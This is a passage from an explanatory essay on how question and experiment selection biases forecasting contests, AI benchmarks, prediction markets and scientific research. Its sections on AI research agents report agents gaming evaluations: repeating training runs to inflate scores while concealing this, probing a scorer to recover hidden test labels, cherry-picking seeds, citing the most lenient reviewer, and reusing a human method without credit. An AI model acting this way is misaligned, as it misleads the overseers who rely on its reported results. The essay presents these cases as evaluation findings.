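Prizes also encourage exaggeration, even when everyone answers the same questions. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by answering honestly. But most tournaments reward the highest-ranked entrants, as the Good Judgment Project did when it gave the top 2% superforecaster status and a paid trip to a conference.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains the distortion with two forecasters competing for one prize on one event. The first thinks the event is 80% likely, and the second thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225, but she cares only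 about the prize.

Andrew Landgraf used this kind of reasoning to win a 2017 competition to predict a US college basketball tournament. He told the organizers that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

No clever ranking formula can solve this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner, some forecasters will have no strict incentive to be honest. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts buy a better chance. For one event and $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

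$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is one minus her Brier score and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average of the same quantity for everyone else. The others' scores don't depend on her report, so she maximizes her chance by maximizing her own expected score. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% wins with probability 50.5% if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

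The lottery gives entrants a reason to forecast honestly, but the winner depends heavily on luck. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning about one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another, and political events are often connected.

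Exaggeration does not always harm the organizer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which averaging strategic forecasts is more accurate than averaging honest ones, but reply that better methods of combining forecasts beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports. An organizer who wants to know what each forecaster believes has more reason to avoid a prize for the top few.

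### Questions for AI forecasters

Having an AI model answer every question on a list takes little effort, so a benchmark can reasonably require answers to all of them. Finding enough questions is harder. Live benchmarks need a steady supply of new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so that the answers can't be in a model's training data.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks either rely on people to select questions, which takes a lot of work, or generate them automatically from recurring data such as economic indicators and sports statistics. These benchmarks include ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, and Metaculus' AI benchmark series. Generating questions from recurring data tends to produce trivial questions, or questions whose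 answers are correlated. Fifty questions about one stock index in the same month provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

Bosse and colleagues had language models write more varied questions. They started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly recent news articles. An AI agent with web access turned each piece into one to seven rough questions, and another agent added exact resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 drafts.

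Separate agents then rated each draft on whether research and good judgment would help a forecaster, whether the wording was clear, and whether an AI agent could resolve the question later. Only drafts with the top rating on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

The resolver was also automatic. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver is wrong about 4.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

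The annulment estimate is based on three cases, so the comparison with Metaculus is rough. The experts who rated a sample of the questions also judged them somewhat less favorably, accepting about three-quarters, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The questions separated stronger forecasters from weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Since 29% of the questions resolved as yes, a constant forecast of 29% would have scored about 0.206. But Gemini 3 Pro, the best forecaster, was also the main resolver. If it misreads resolution criteria the same way in both roles, some of its lead over GPT-5 may come from those shared errors.

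### Research questions from outside

Organizers can also set the questions for AI research agents. The agents then can't pick an easy problem, but they usually still decide which experiments to run.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* took its questions from two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas of language models. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. These authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing time to produce a paper on each question. The original authors graded the agents' papers like conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave them a 2 and a 1.

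Apart from one software fault, the agents handled the engineering without human help, but they chose their experiments badly. The agent working on personas had planned to spend around 40 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped after five hours, having tried one and seen some positive results. A reviewer complained that it seemed to have hand-picked the five main character traits it studied. The agent's final review had already described those traits as "the friendliest possible case".

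Assigning the question therefore didn't stop the agent from choosing an easy way to test it. The evidence suggests poor judgment more than an attempt to inflate the results, since both agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments failed and ended up with negative findings. But both agents gave too much weight to a favorable reviewer. They could send drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and both cited the most lenient one in their final reports, although their own reviews never recommended acceptance.

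The human judges had their own biases. They knew an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and some of them had helped set up the study. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge these problems and add that the study's leaders are known for their position in the debate about AI improving itself. Blind peer review would remove some of the bias but add noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. The two grades were so low that modest bias probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, but two papers are a small sample.

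A numerical target makes judging easier. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a way of improving an already trained language model. The organizers compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

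GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% when adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Although the question and the target were fixed, the agents could still choose which results to report.

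The test also shows how quickly outside questions become outdated. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models seemed to have memorized the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly reimplementing the human method without acknowledging its source. An organizer who uses published discoveries as questions has to replace them with each new generation of models.

Agents have done much better on a problem with a fast automatic score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic the task of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning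 earlier methods and reached 0.23 on test data held out from training. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

When the organizers gave each agent a different research direction to start from, the team improved faster and finished with a higher score than when the agents chose their own directions. Agents that chose for themselves soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers.

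The organizers meant to hide the test answers, but agents could recover some of them because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about. They also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

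New data provides a better test than the original score. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to new datasets in mathematics and coding. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. A third attempt, on one of Anthropic's production models, produced a half-point improvement, which was within the noise. The agents made real progress on the assigned problem, but the score of 0.97 overstated how widely their methods would work.

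### What organizers prefer to ask

Organizers also choose questions for their own reasons, most commonly because a question is easy to resolve. Resolving one of Bosse and colleagues' questions by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with AI assistance. Their automatic resolver was faster but struggled with long documents and websites that require filling in a form. A draft question had to seem certain to be resolvable by such an agent, and this requirement favored events that the press covers widely over obscure ones recorded in a database.

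Deadlines narrow the pool of questions further. A tournament that must rank its entrants within nine months can't ask about the next 20 years. In AI research, the same preference leads organizers to choose problems that can be scored automatically. Agents will look more capable on such problems than on open-ended research, and nobody yet knows how much of AI progress depends on each.

A forecasting company is also tempted to write questions that look harder than they are, because it can advertise its accuracy on them. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution has announced a plan, a question about whether it will carry out the plan within three months almost always resolves as no. To a customer, a list of such questions looks like a serious test of political judgment. But if 97% resolve as no, someone who says 3% every time will score about 0.029.

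Customers can protect themselves by writing their own questions, as many of Good Judgment Inc.'s clients now do. They can also ask the company to publish the score that forecasting the base rate every time would have earned on the same questions.

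## Listing and wording questions in prediction markets

The largest prediction markets also don't let forecasters choose the questions. The exchange chooses them, and because it earns fees when people trade, its reasons for choosing a question differ from a tournament organizer's. Traders still decide which markets to enter, but the price limits how much they can earn from an easy question.

To turn a question into a market, someone writes a contract that lists the possible outcomes, names a source to settle them, sets a deadline and states what each share pays. In October 2024, for example, Polymarket opened a market on whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, a day after the film's trailer was released. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) report that the contract offered 15 names and an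 "other/multiple" option and attracted $44 million in trading. The film named someone who was not among the original 15, so without the last option the list would have had no correct answer.

### Who may create a market

Kalshi and the Iowa Electronic Markets decide which markets to list, and traders choose among them. A trader who suggests a question because she knows the answer still has to persuade the exchange to list it.

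Other platforms, such as the early blockchain platform Augur, let any user create a market without review. Rahman and colleagues explain that open creation allows niche topics and lets a market open as soon as news breaks, but also produces badly worded questions, duplicates and unlawful topics. In 2018, markets on assassinations appeared on Augur. A website that listed Augur's markets removed the assassination markets, but people could still trade them directly through the underlying software.

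Letting anyone create a market weakens the separation between who chooses the question and who answers it. Letting creators trade in their own markets, as Manifold does, removes that separation. A creator who trades wants a question that is easy for her but looks uncertain to others, because nobody would bet against her if everyone found it easy. If she has seen a company's delivery schedule, she can create a market on whether a product will ship by Friday and buy "yes" shares at 50 cents. Her profits would be weak evidence of her forecasting skill. She also writes the rules, so she can include a condition whose effect other traders are likely to miss.

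Some designs make a market's creator risk money. In Truthcoin, a 2014 proposal that influenced Augur, the creator sets the opening odds and pays into a fund that covers traders' winnings. If she sets poor odds, better-informed traders profit at her expense, up to the size of the fund. This gives her a reason to choose questions she can price accurately, which is a milder form of picking easy questions. On Polymarket, the creator sets no odds and risks no money. The first trader pays $1 for one "yes" share and one "no" share, then waits for someone to buy one of them.

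Hybrid platforms ask the proposer for a stake. The market opens immediately, but a company or a vote of token holders can later remove it and take the stake. Suppose a bad question would earn its proposer $v$ if it survived, the stake is $D$, and reviewers catch bad questions with probability $c$. Proposing it loses money on average only if

$$D > \frac{1-c}{c}\,v.$$

If reviewers catch half of the bad questions, the stake has to exceed the potential gain to deter people from proposing them. If they catch a tenth, it has to be more than nine times the gain, which would also deter many honest proposers. Review mainly catches faulty wording and forbidden topics. A clear, lawful question to which the proposer already knows the answer would probably pass, so a stake improves the questions without stopping proposers from trading on them. Banning proposers from trading would do that, but a ban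 is hard to enforce where people can open several accounts.

### Self-certification in the United States

US exchanges that offer these contracts to the public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar products. Until 2000, an exchange needed the commission's approval to list a new contract. Now the exchange can certify for itself that the contract complies with the law.

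The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, describes how an exchange lists a contract. The exchange must assess whether the contract meets the legal requirements, including that it is "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It can list the contract on the next business day after filing its certification. It may ask for approval instead of certifying the contract itself.

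The commission has limited power to stop a listing afterward. It can suspend one while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks a change to the contract's terms. For example, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 24, 2026)* (2026), the commission announced on July 9, 2026, that it would stay a self-certified plan for round-the-clock trading in crude oil futures, which could have begun the next day. The commission can also block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

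These rules don't require a question to be worth asking. The June proposal would make a contract's usefulness for gathering information one factor in the public-interest decision, but only for contracts in the listed categories.

In June 2026, Kalshi self-certified contracts on decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the filing covers five outcomes: full approval, accelerated or limited authorization, a letter declining to approve the application as it stands, withdrawal by the drug's sponsor, and no qualifying action in time. It also sets a position-accountability level of $25,000 per member for each contract, which is the size of holding that triggers extra scrutiny by the exchange.

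An earlier set of terms, Kalshi's *Will the FDA approve &lt;drug&gt; before &lt;date&gt;?*, allowed only a yes or no answer. A refusal, a withdrawal and a missed deadline all resolved to "no", so a low price didn't show whether traders expected a rejection or a delay. Separate contracts on the five outcomes can show this.

The source has changed too. The earlier terms list 26 possible sources, from the FDA to television networks, while the June filing names only one company, AppliedXL. Integrity Research's *AppliedXL Partners with Kalshi to Launch Biotech Prediction Markets Pilot* reports that AppliedXL also defines how to interpret the result before trading opens. Having the resolver help write the question should reduce later disputes about what it meant, but traders have to rely on one company for both tasks.

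Kalshi bars people with inside information or influence over the decision from trading these contracts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kalshi has also begun to score new markets for such risks, partly by whether the outcome depends on one person's decision.

### The warning about templates

Kalshi's earlier drug contract is a template in which the exchange fills in the drug and the date, and the exchange lists new versions at its own discretion. Other templates are much broader. One Kalshi filing is titled "Will &lt;political and economic outcomes&gt; occur in &lt;events&gt;?", which leaves almost the entire question blank.

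On July 24, 2026, the CFTC's market oversight staff warned exchanges that broad, template-style certifications, which combine many possible contracts in one filing, "should not be submitted" (announcement reproduced in Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series*, 2026). Staff can't tell from such a filing whether the exchange has properly assessed each contract's data source and settlement method.

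The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) explains that someone who stands to win a bet may try to manipulate the figure that settles it, and that this is easier with some sources than with others. A safe source for one contract therefore doesn't show that the next contract is safe. In Mondaq's medical example, an approval date and a count of adverse events present different risks even though both concern the same kind of product.

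Exchanges can still certify closely related contracts as a class. Each contract must refer to a specific contract that the exchange has already certified or that the commission has approved, and must use the same underlying subject, data sources and calculation methods. Otherwise, the exchange can certify contracts individually or seek approval. If a filing is inadequate, staff may recommend a suspension or require the exchange to withdraw the filing and submit the contracts separately.

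The warning limits how many questions an exchange can certify at once, but the exchange still chooses them. An exchange may also be able to change a contract later. In an earlier filing, Kalshi reserved the right to replace the data source and alter related terms after trading began if something threatened the source's reliability.

### When the rules don't settle the answer

Even simple questions can have disputed answers. Rahman and colleagues collected examples from Polymarket's most popular markets. Traders disagreed over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit when he appeared in a matching jacket and trousers with patch pockets. A market on whether a US strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility had no reliable source, because the two governments gave different accounts and no neutral party could inspect the site.

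Polymarket can add a clarification while a market is open, but this may change the question after people have bet on it. Traders who miss the clarification are at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues suggest announcing clarifications in advance, publishing them at a fixed time of day and canceling outstanding orders first.

A trader can avoid unclear markets. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) ran a trading agent built on Google's Gemini 3 on Kalshi for 26 days. (Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.) They dropped a market on the month's top AI model because its rule required only that a particular Claude model be "top-ranked" on April 30. The rule didn't name a ranking, and the well-known rankings can differ. Later versions of the contract named one.

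They also excluded markets on whether a public figure would mention a certain word, because language models had done much worse on these in earlier tests. They skipped markets where trading closed more than an hour after the event had resolved. A good result from this agent therefore applies to relatively clear questions, selected by rules that its designers set in advance.

Even a clear rule can differ from what a question's title suggests. One of the live trades by Gu and colleagues' agent was on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would be above 415 million barrels on April 1, 2026. The reserve held 415.44 million, and the government had announced a large release of oil, so "yes" shares fell to 12 cents. The agent noticed that the official report measured the reserve on Friday mornings, too early to include the first shipments. It bought 81 shares and sold them for 87 cents each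 the next day. Oil did soon leave the reserve, as the low price suggested, but too late to affect the contract's outcome.

### What 800,000 contracts reveal at launch

In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) tested how much of a market's future one can predict from its contract alone. The study covers 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets, nearly all of those listed between January 2023 and May 2026. Its models used the topic, the wording, the resolution rules, the named source and details such as the planned duration, but not prices or anything else that became known after listing.

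The best of the main models explained about 75% of the variation in trading volume, measured on a logarithmic scale. Given one market that reached $1,000 in volume and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time. Most of the information came from the topic. In a simpler series of models, basic contract features explained 22% of the variation, and adding the topic explained another 29 percentage points. Wording added about two points, and the design of the rules added less than one.

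Precisely worded markets still tended to attract more trading. Mahrous gave contracts one point each for naming a source, a date and a specific quantity, and deducted for vague phrases. Of the markets that scored three, 83% reached $1,000 in trading volume, compared with 50.5% of those that scored zero. An exchange that wants volume therefore has some reason to write clear questions, though it gains far more by choosing a popular subject.

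When Mahrous trained the model on past quarters and tested it on later ones, its accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 94% to 57.7%, where 50% is chance. Polymarket had changed the kinds of questions it listed. About three-quarters of the whole sample dates from 2026, and 77% of the later test markets used question forms absent from the training data. An exchange could use such a model to screen proposals but would have to retrain it at least every quarter.

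Disputes are rare. Traders formally challenged 1,634 of the 529,408 markets with a record of the resolution process, or 0.31%. A model that ranked markets by dispute risk placed a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time, but its ranking would be hard to act on. Reviewing the riskiest 5% of contracts would catch about 27% of the disputes, and more than 98% of the reviewed contracts would never be disputed.

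To find which wording is associated with disputes, Mahrous compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed markets on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Mahrous compared the sources separately.

| Feature of the contract | Odds of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Rules one school grade harder to read | 23% higher |
| No identifiable source, compared with an automatic data feed | About 5 times as high |
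| Any clause about unusual cases, such as a postponement | 3.8 times as high |
| Fuller coverage of unusual cases, among contracts with such a clause | Lower |

Clauses about unusual cases probably don't cause disputes. Mahrous suggests that contract writers add them when they expect trouble, and that the more complete of these riskier contracts fare better.

The amount of money at stake may also explain part of the pattern. Disputed markets make up 0.31% of this group but 8.6% of its trading volume, and people have more reason to challenge a result when more money depends on it. The matching didn't control for volume, and contracts with harder text and more clauses about unusual cases also attracted more trade. Some badly worded contracts may have gone undisputed because nobody had much money in them.

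### What a price does to easy selection

A trader profits only from errors in the price, so choosing her own markets distorts her results less than choosing her own questions distorts a forecaster's average Brier score. For example, if the invented research agent could only buy shares in the result it expects, instead of collecting a reward for each confirmed prediction, it would profit only where the price was wrong.

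| Kind of experiment | Agent's probability | Profit per share if the price is well informed on routine results | Profit per share if every price is 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 0 cents (price 95) | 45 cents |
| Contested | 60% | 10 cents (price 50) | 10 cents |
| Noise | 50% | 0 cents (price 50) | 0 cents |

In the first market, other traders already know the routine results as well as the agent does, so it can profit only from the contested experiments, which are also the informative ones. In the second market, nobody else has traded, so the agent returns to routine experiments. The remedy therefore depends on other informed traders, and obscure research questions are likely to have few of them.

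Profit is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Suppose a trader forecasts $p$, the price is $r$ and the true probability is $q$. Under the betting strategy that Gu and colleagues derive from the Brier score, she buys $2(p-r)$ shares, or bets on "no" if this is negative. Ignoring fees and any effect of her own trade on the price, her expected profit is

$$2(p-r)(q-r) = \left[(r-q)^2 - (p-q)^2\right] + (p-r)^2.$$

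The bracket is her advantage in accuracy over the price, and the last term is the size of her disagreement with it. The question's uncertainty, $q(1-q)$, cancels out here too, but she can profit even when her forecast is worse than the market's. If she says 90%, the price is 50 cents and the truth is 60%, her expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.08, yet her expected profit is 8 cents. She profits because she was right that the price was too low, even though she greatly overestimated how far.

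Traders also leave many questions alone. Gu and colleagues' agent issued 1,605 forecasts, some of them repeats for the same market, but traded in only 129 markets. It considered only markets closing within two weeks, to avoid tying up its money. It paid $26.31 in fees on 2,657 shares, about one cent each, so correcting a very small pricing error would often have cost more than it earned. Long-term questions and nearly correct prices therefore attract less attention, even when a better forecast would be valuable to someone else.

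### The questions that bring in fees

An exchange that only matches buyers with sellers has no stake in who wins, so it is more neutral in choosing questions than a market creator who has bet on the answer. But its fees depend on trading, and exchanges also run programs that reward trading directly. In August 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory on deficiencies in exchanges' filings for such programs. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, read the advisory as a sign of closer scrutiny.

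Polymarket's listings suggest that pursuing trading volume can lead a platform to list many questions of little use to outsiders. In Mahrous's sample, 343,098 markets (43%) were on whether a cryptocurrency would go up or down within a 15-minute window, and about 70% of these reached $1,000 in trading. Politics and media together made up 2.5% of the sample. For most people outside the market, the answers to the cryptocurrency questions are about as useful as the results of the coin flips in the invented pool of experiments.

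Popular questions can be important too. Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election drew more than $3.6 billion, about 5% of all trading in the sample. Novelty also attracts traders. After allowing for topic and period, the first market of its kind had roughly four times the volume of others. But copying a template costs an exchange very little, and hundreds of thousands of modestly popular copies can bring in a lot of fees.

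A question that is valuable to a hospital or a research funder may attract almost no traders. A sponsor can then pay for an automated bookmaker, a program that always offers a price and covers any losses from a fixed fund. The first informed trader can profit by correcting the price without waiting for someone else to bet against her, and the sponsor knows in advance the most it can lose.

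## Drawing experiments at random or letting an adversary pick them

Tournament organizers tend to choose questions that are cheap to resolve, and exchanges choose questions that bring in fees. Drawing questions at random avoids both biases. An adversary earns more when the answerer does badly, so it has no reason to pick questions the answerer already knows. But random selection wastes many experiments on results that everyone expects, and an adversary may waste them on results that nobody could predict.

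### Random choice in a simulated science

Scientists usually choose an experiment because they want to support a theory, refute it or compare it with another. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, a 2022 preprint by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, used a computer simulation to test these approaches against choosing experiments at random.

In each run, a group of 5 or 10 artificial scientists faces a different hidden world. The world is a probability distribution over objects with 20 or 100 measurable properties, and the objects fall into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. The objects could be, for example, members of an alien species, with properties such as height, weight and memory. Some properties are related, so an agent that has learned these relationships can infer some properties from others.

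To run an experiment, an agent fixes the value of one property, and the simulation draws an object with that value. The agent then records all the object's properties or a random half of them. Its theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each object into three or six numbers and reconstructs the object from them. The theory's error is the squared difference between the objects and their reconstructions. Agents also share data or theories with each other.

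Dubova and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the next experiment. The table shows how each strategy's error differed from that of random choice, estimated from 9,060 runs with the other settings held constant. The error is measured in units specific to the simulation.

| Strategy | Where the agent looks next | Error on the group's own data | Error on the full truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |
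| Novelty | Far from everything it has seen | +158 | +262 |
| Disagreement and falsification | Near an observation that fits both descriptions below | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | Near an observation its theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | Near an observation on which its theory and a colleague's differ | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | Near an observation its theory explains well but a colleague's theory treats differently | −431 | +720 |
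| Confirmation | Near an observation its theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |

Agents that sought confirmation had the lowest error on the data they had collected and the highest error on the full truth. They behaved much like an agent that selects easy experiments, although they received no reward for correct predictions. Falsification, which many scientists regard as the gold standard, also did clearly worse than random choice.

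The agents guided by theories collected less varied data than the random ones, and the variety shrank over time. Less varied data is easier to explain, so these agents' theories looked good on the data they had collected. The novelty seekers collected varied data, but a disproportionate share of it came from parts of the world with few objects.

A funder who sees only how well each group explains its own data would rank the strategies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. That measure is more useful for comparing groups that choose experiments in the same way. Across all the runs, groups with lower error on their own data also tended to have lower error on the truth.

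Two further sets of simulations gave the other strategies a better chance. In one, novelty seekers could start after a single random observation instead of ten, in case variety mattered most at the beginning. Random choice still did better once a group had collected 40 to 60 observations. In the other, each agent began with a theory already trained on 10, 50 or 100 random observations, but the ranking stayed the same.

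### Objections and a follow-up

The study appeared in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026. The Santa Fe Institute's press release about it, *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), reports Dubova's own caution that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

One reason for caution is that the simulation measures success by average accuracy over the whole world, which favors broad coverage. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that a group whose members each mastered one area would score badly. A scientist who discovered a rare but important effect and neglected everything else would also score badly.

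The worlds have up to 100 dimensions, but an agent controls only one of them in each experiment, so random experiments cover the possibilities fairly easily. In a laboratory, an effect may appear only at a particular combination of settings. Twenty random experiments will find an effect 88% of the time if it requires one setting to be within a certain tenth of its range, but only 2% of the time if it requires each of three settings to be.

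The rules also handicapped the agents guided by theories. These agents chose 10% of their experiments at random and had to sample the rest near something they had already seen. Someone seriously trying to refute a theory would test it where it is most likely to fail, however far that is from earlier observations.

*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, 2023) removed that restriction. It used four published models of human cognition as the hidden truth. These models describe how people categorize objects, choose between gambles, name the ink color of color words, and switch between tasks. A program fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and then chose ten new experimental conditions from all those permitted in each of 50 rounds.

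| Strategy | Conditions chosen | Result against random choice on the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Those farthest from earlier ones | No detectable difference on any |
| Least confident | Those where the prediction is closest to 50% | Worse on one, no detectable difference on three |
| Model comparison | Those where two regressions disagree most | Worse on all four |
| Falsification | Those where a neural network expects the largest error | Better on one, worse on three |

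Falsification came out ahead on the gambles, where it reduced the error by about 2%. Where it did worse, the gap was mostly larger, and on task switching its error grew as it collected more data. These results weaken the objection that Dubova and colleagues' agents failed only because they had to stay near old data. But the regressions could reproduce only the basic effects of each cognitive model, so two of them could differ in their predictions about a detail while both containing the same mistake.

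### When disagreement is a good guide

Choosing experiments on which candidate models disagree can work very well if one of the models is close to the truth. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) watched an artificial agent choose repeatedly between options that sometimes give a reward, and tried to infer how it learns. Each experiment is a schedule of which options will be rewarded at each step. Their system, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, trains many small neural networks of varying complexity on the data so far, keeps several plausible ones, and searches for the schedule on which their predictions disagree most.

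The measure of disagreement compares how well each model predicts its own simulated behavior with how well the other models predict it:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\ell_{ii}-\ell_{ij}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of models, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log probability that model $j$ assigns to behavior simulated from model $i$. If every model predicts a fair coin flip, the two terms are equal and the experiment scores zero. Noise therefore doesn't raise an experiment's score, at least when the models predict it as noise.

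After 100 experiments, all eight runs of ATLAS had recovered the correct structure of both learning agents. Randomly chosen experiments took 1,000 to do the same. Expert-designed experiments also took 1,000 for one agent and never recovered the structure of the other. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a language model proposes hypotheses and the system chooses experiments to distinguish between them. The paper reports that the system recovered hidden mechanisms with fewer experiments than earlier methods, but that its performance depends on the quality of the hypotheses.

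*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) examines a case where all the hypotheses are wrong in the same place. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to discover an equation by choosing 24 measurements over 12 rounds. The true curve was smooth except for a narrow peak covering 7% of one variable's range, and none of the starting data fell within the peak.

| Chooser | Trials with a measurement inside the peak | Trials solved |
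|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 |
| Random draws (calculated) | 82% | Not tested |
| Always halving the widest gap | 32 of 32 | Not tested |

Smooth curves fitted to the starting data agreed with each other where the peak lay, so the disagreement between them gave no reason to look there. GPT-6.1-Sol followed that disagreement more closely than Sonnet did and spent its rounds separating curves that typically differed by less than the measurement noise. (The gap-halving rule had some help, since it knew which variable contained the peak.)

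Finding the peak was rarely enough to solve a trial. In a larger set of trials, Sonnet solved all ten in which it measured three or more positions inside the peak, but only one of the 22 in which it measured one or two. Random draws would put three measurements there in only about 23% of trials. Cang therefore recommends spreading the early experiments across the gaps and then concentrating on whatever looks odd. A designer could do this by drawing the first experiments at random or at even intervals, then letting a chooser guided by disagreement pick the rest.

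### Writing the list to draw from

Someone has to list the possible experiments before any can be drawn at random. Jessica Hullman points out in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a blog post about the preprint, that sampling a space at random already implies some theory of what the space contains. *Experiment commensurability does not necessitate research consolidation*, a commentary on a related proposal, adds that some combinations of context and population may be impossible or too unlikely to matter.

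AI agents could write the list, but they tend to suggest similar experiments. *rTaste* (2026) gave research agents a paper as inspiration and let them choose their own question. Of the experiments they proposed, 44% matched an entry on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone.

An answerer that writes the list of experiments can also pad it. Suppose the invented agent adds 300 routine experiments to its pool of 100. A uniform draw of 20 now contains one contested experiment on average instead of four, and the agent's expected Brier score improves from 0.096 to 0.060. The draw is still random, but the agent has recovered most of the advantage it lost when it stopped choosing the experiments.

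One protection is to sort the list before drawing from it. If the organizer has a rough idea of which experiments are contested, drawing ten of those and ten from the rest of the original pool would yield about 12.4 bits of useful information on average, compared with 8.2 from a uniform draw. Drawing with published probabilities can also help preserve the answerer's incentive to forecast honestly when its forecasts influence which experiments are chosen.

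### Paying an adversary for mistakes

An adversary doesn't need anyone to sort the list, because it looks for the answerer's weak spots itself. The simplest incentive is to reward it with the answerer's Brier score. In the invented pool, the adversary then scores slightly more by picking a coin flip than by picking a contested experiment, and very little by picking a routine one.

With a budget of five experiments, the adversary runs the five coin flips and nobody learns anything useful. With a budget of 20, it runs the five coin flips and 15 contested experiments, so it does better than a uniform draw. But an adversary that can write its own experiments will never run out of coin flips.

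The remedy is to pay the adversary only for losses that someone else could have avoided. Let $p$ be the answerer's forecast, $r$ the forecast of a reference forecaster and $q$ the true probability. The expected difference between their Brier scores is

$$(p-q)^2-(r-q)^2,$$

since the question's own uncertainty cancels here too. On a fair coin flip, an answerer who says 50% has no avoidable loss, so the adversary earns at most zero. If the answerer foolishly says 70%, the adversary can earn 0.04, but then it has at least exposed a real mistake.

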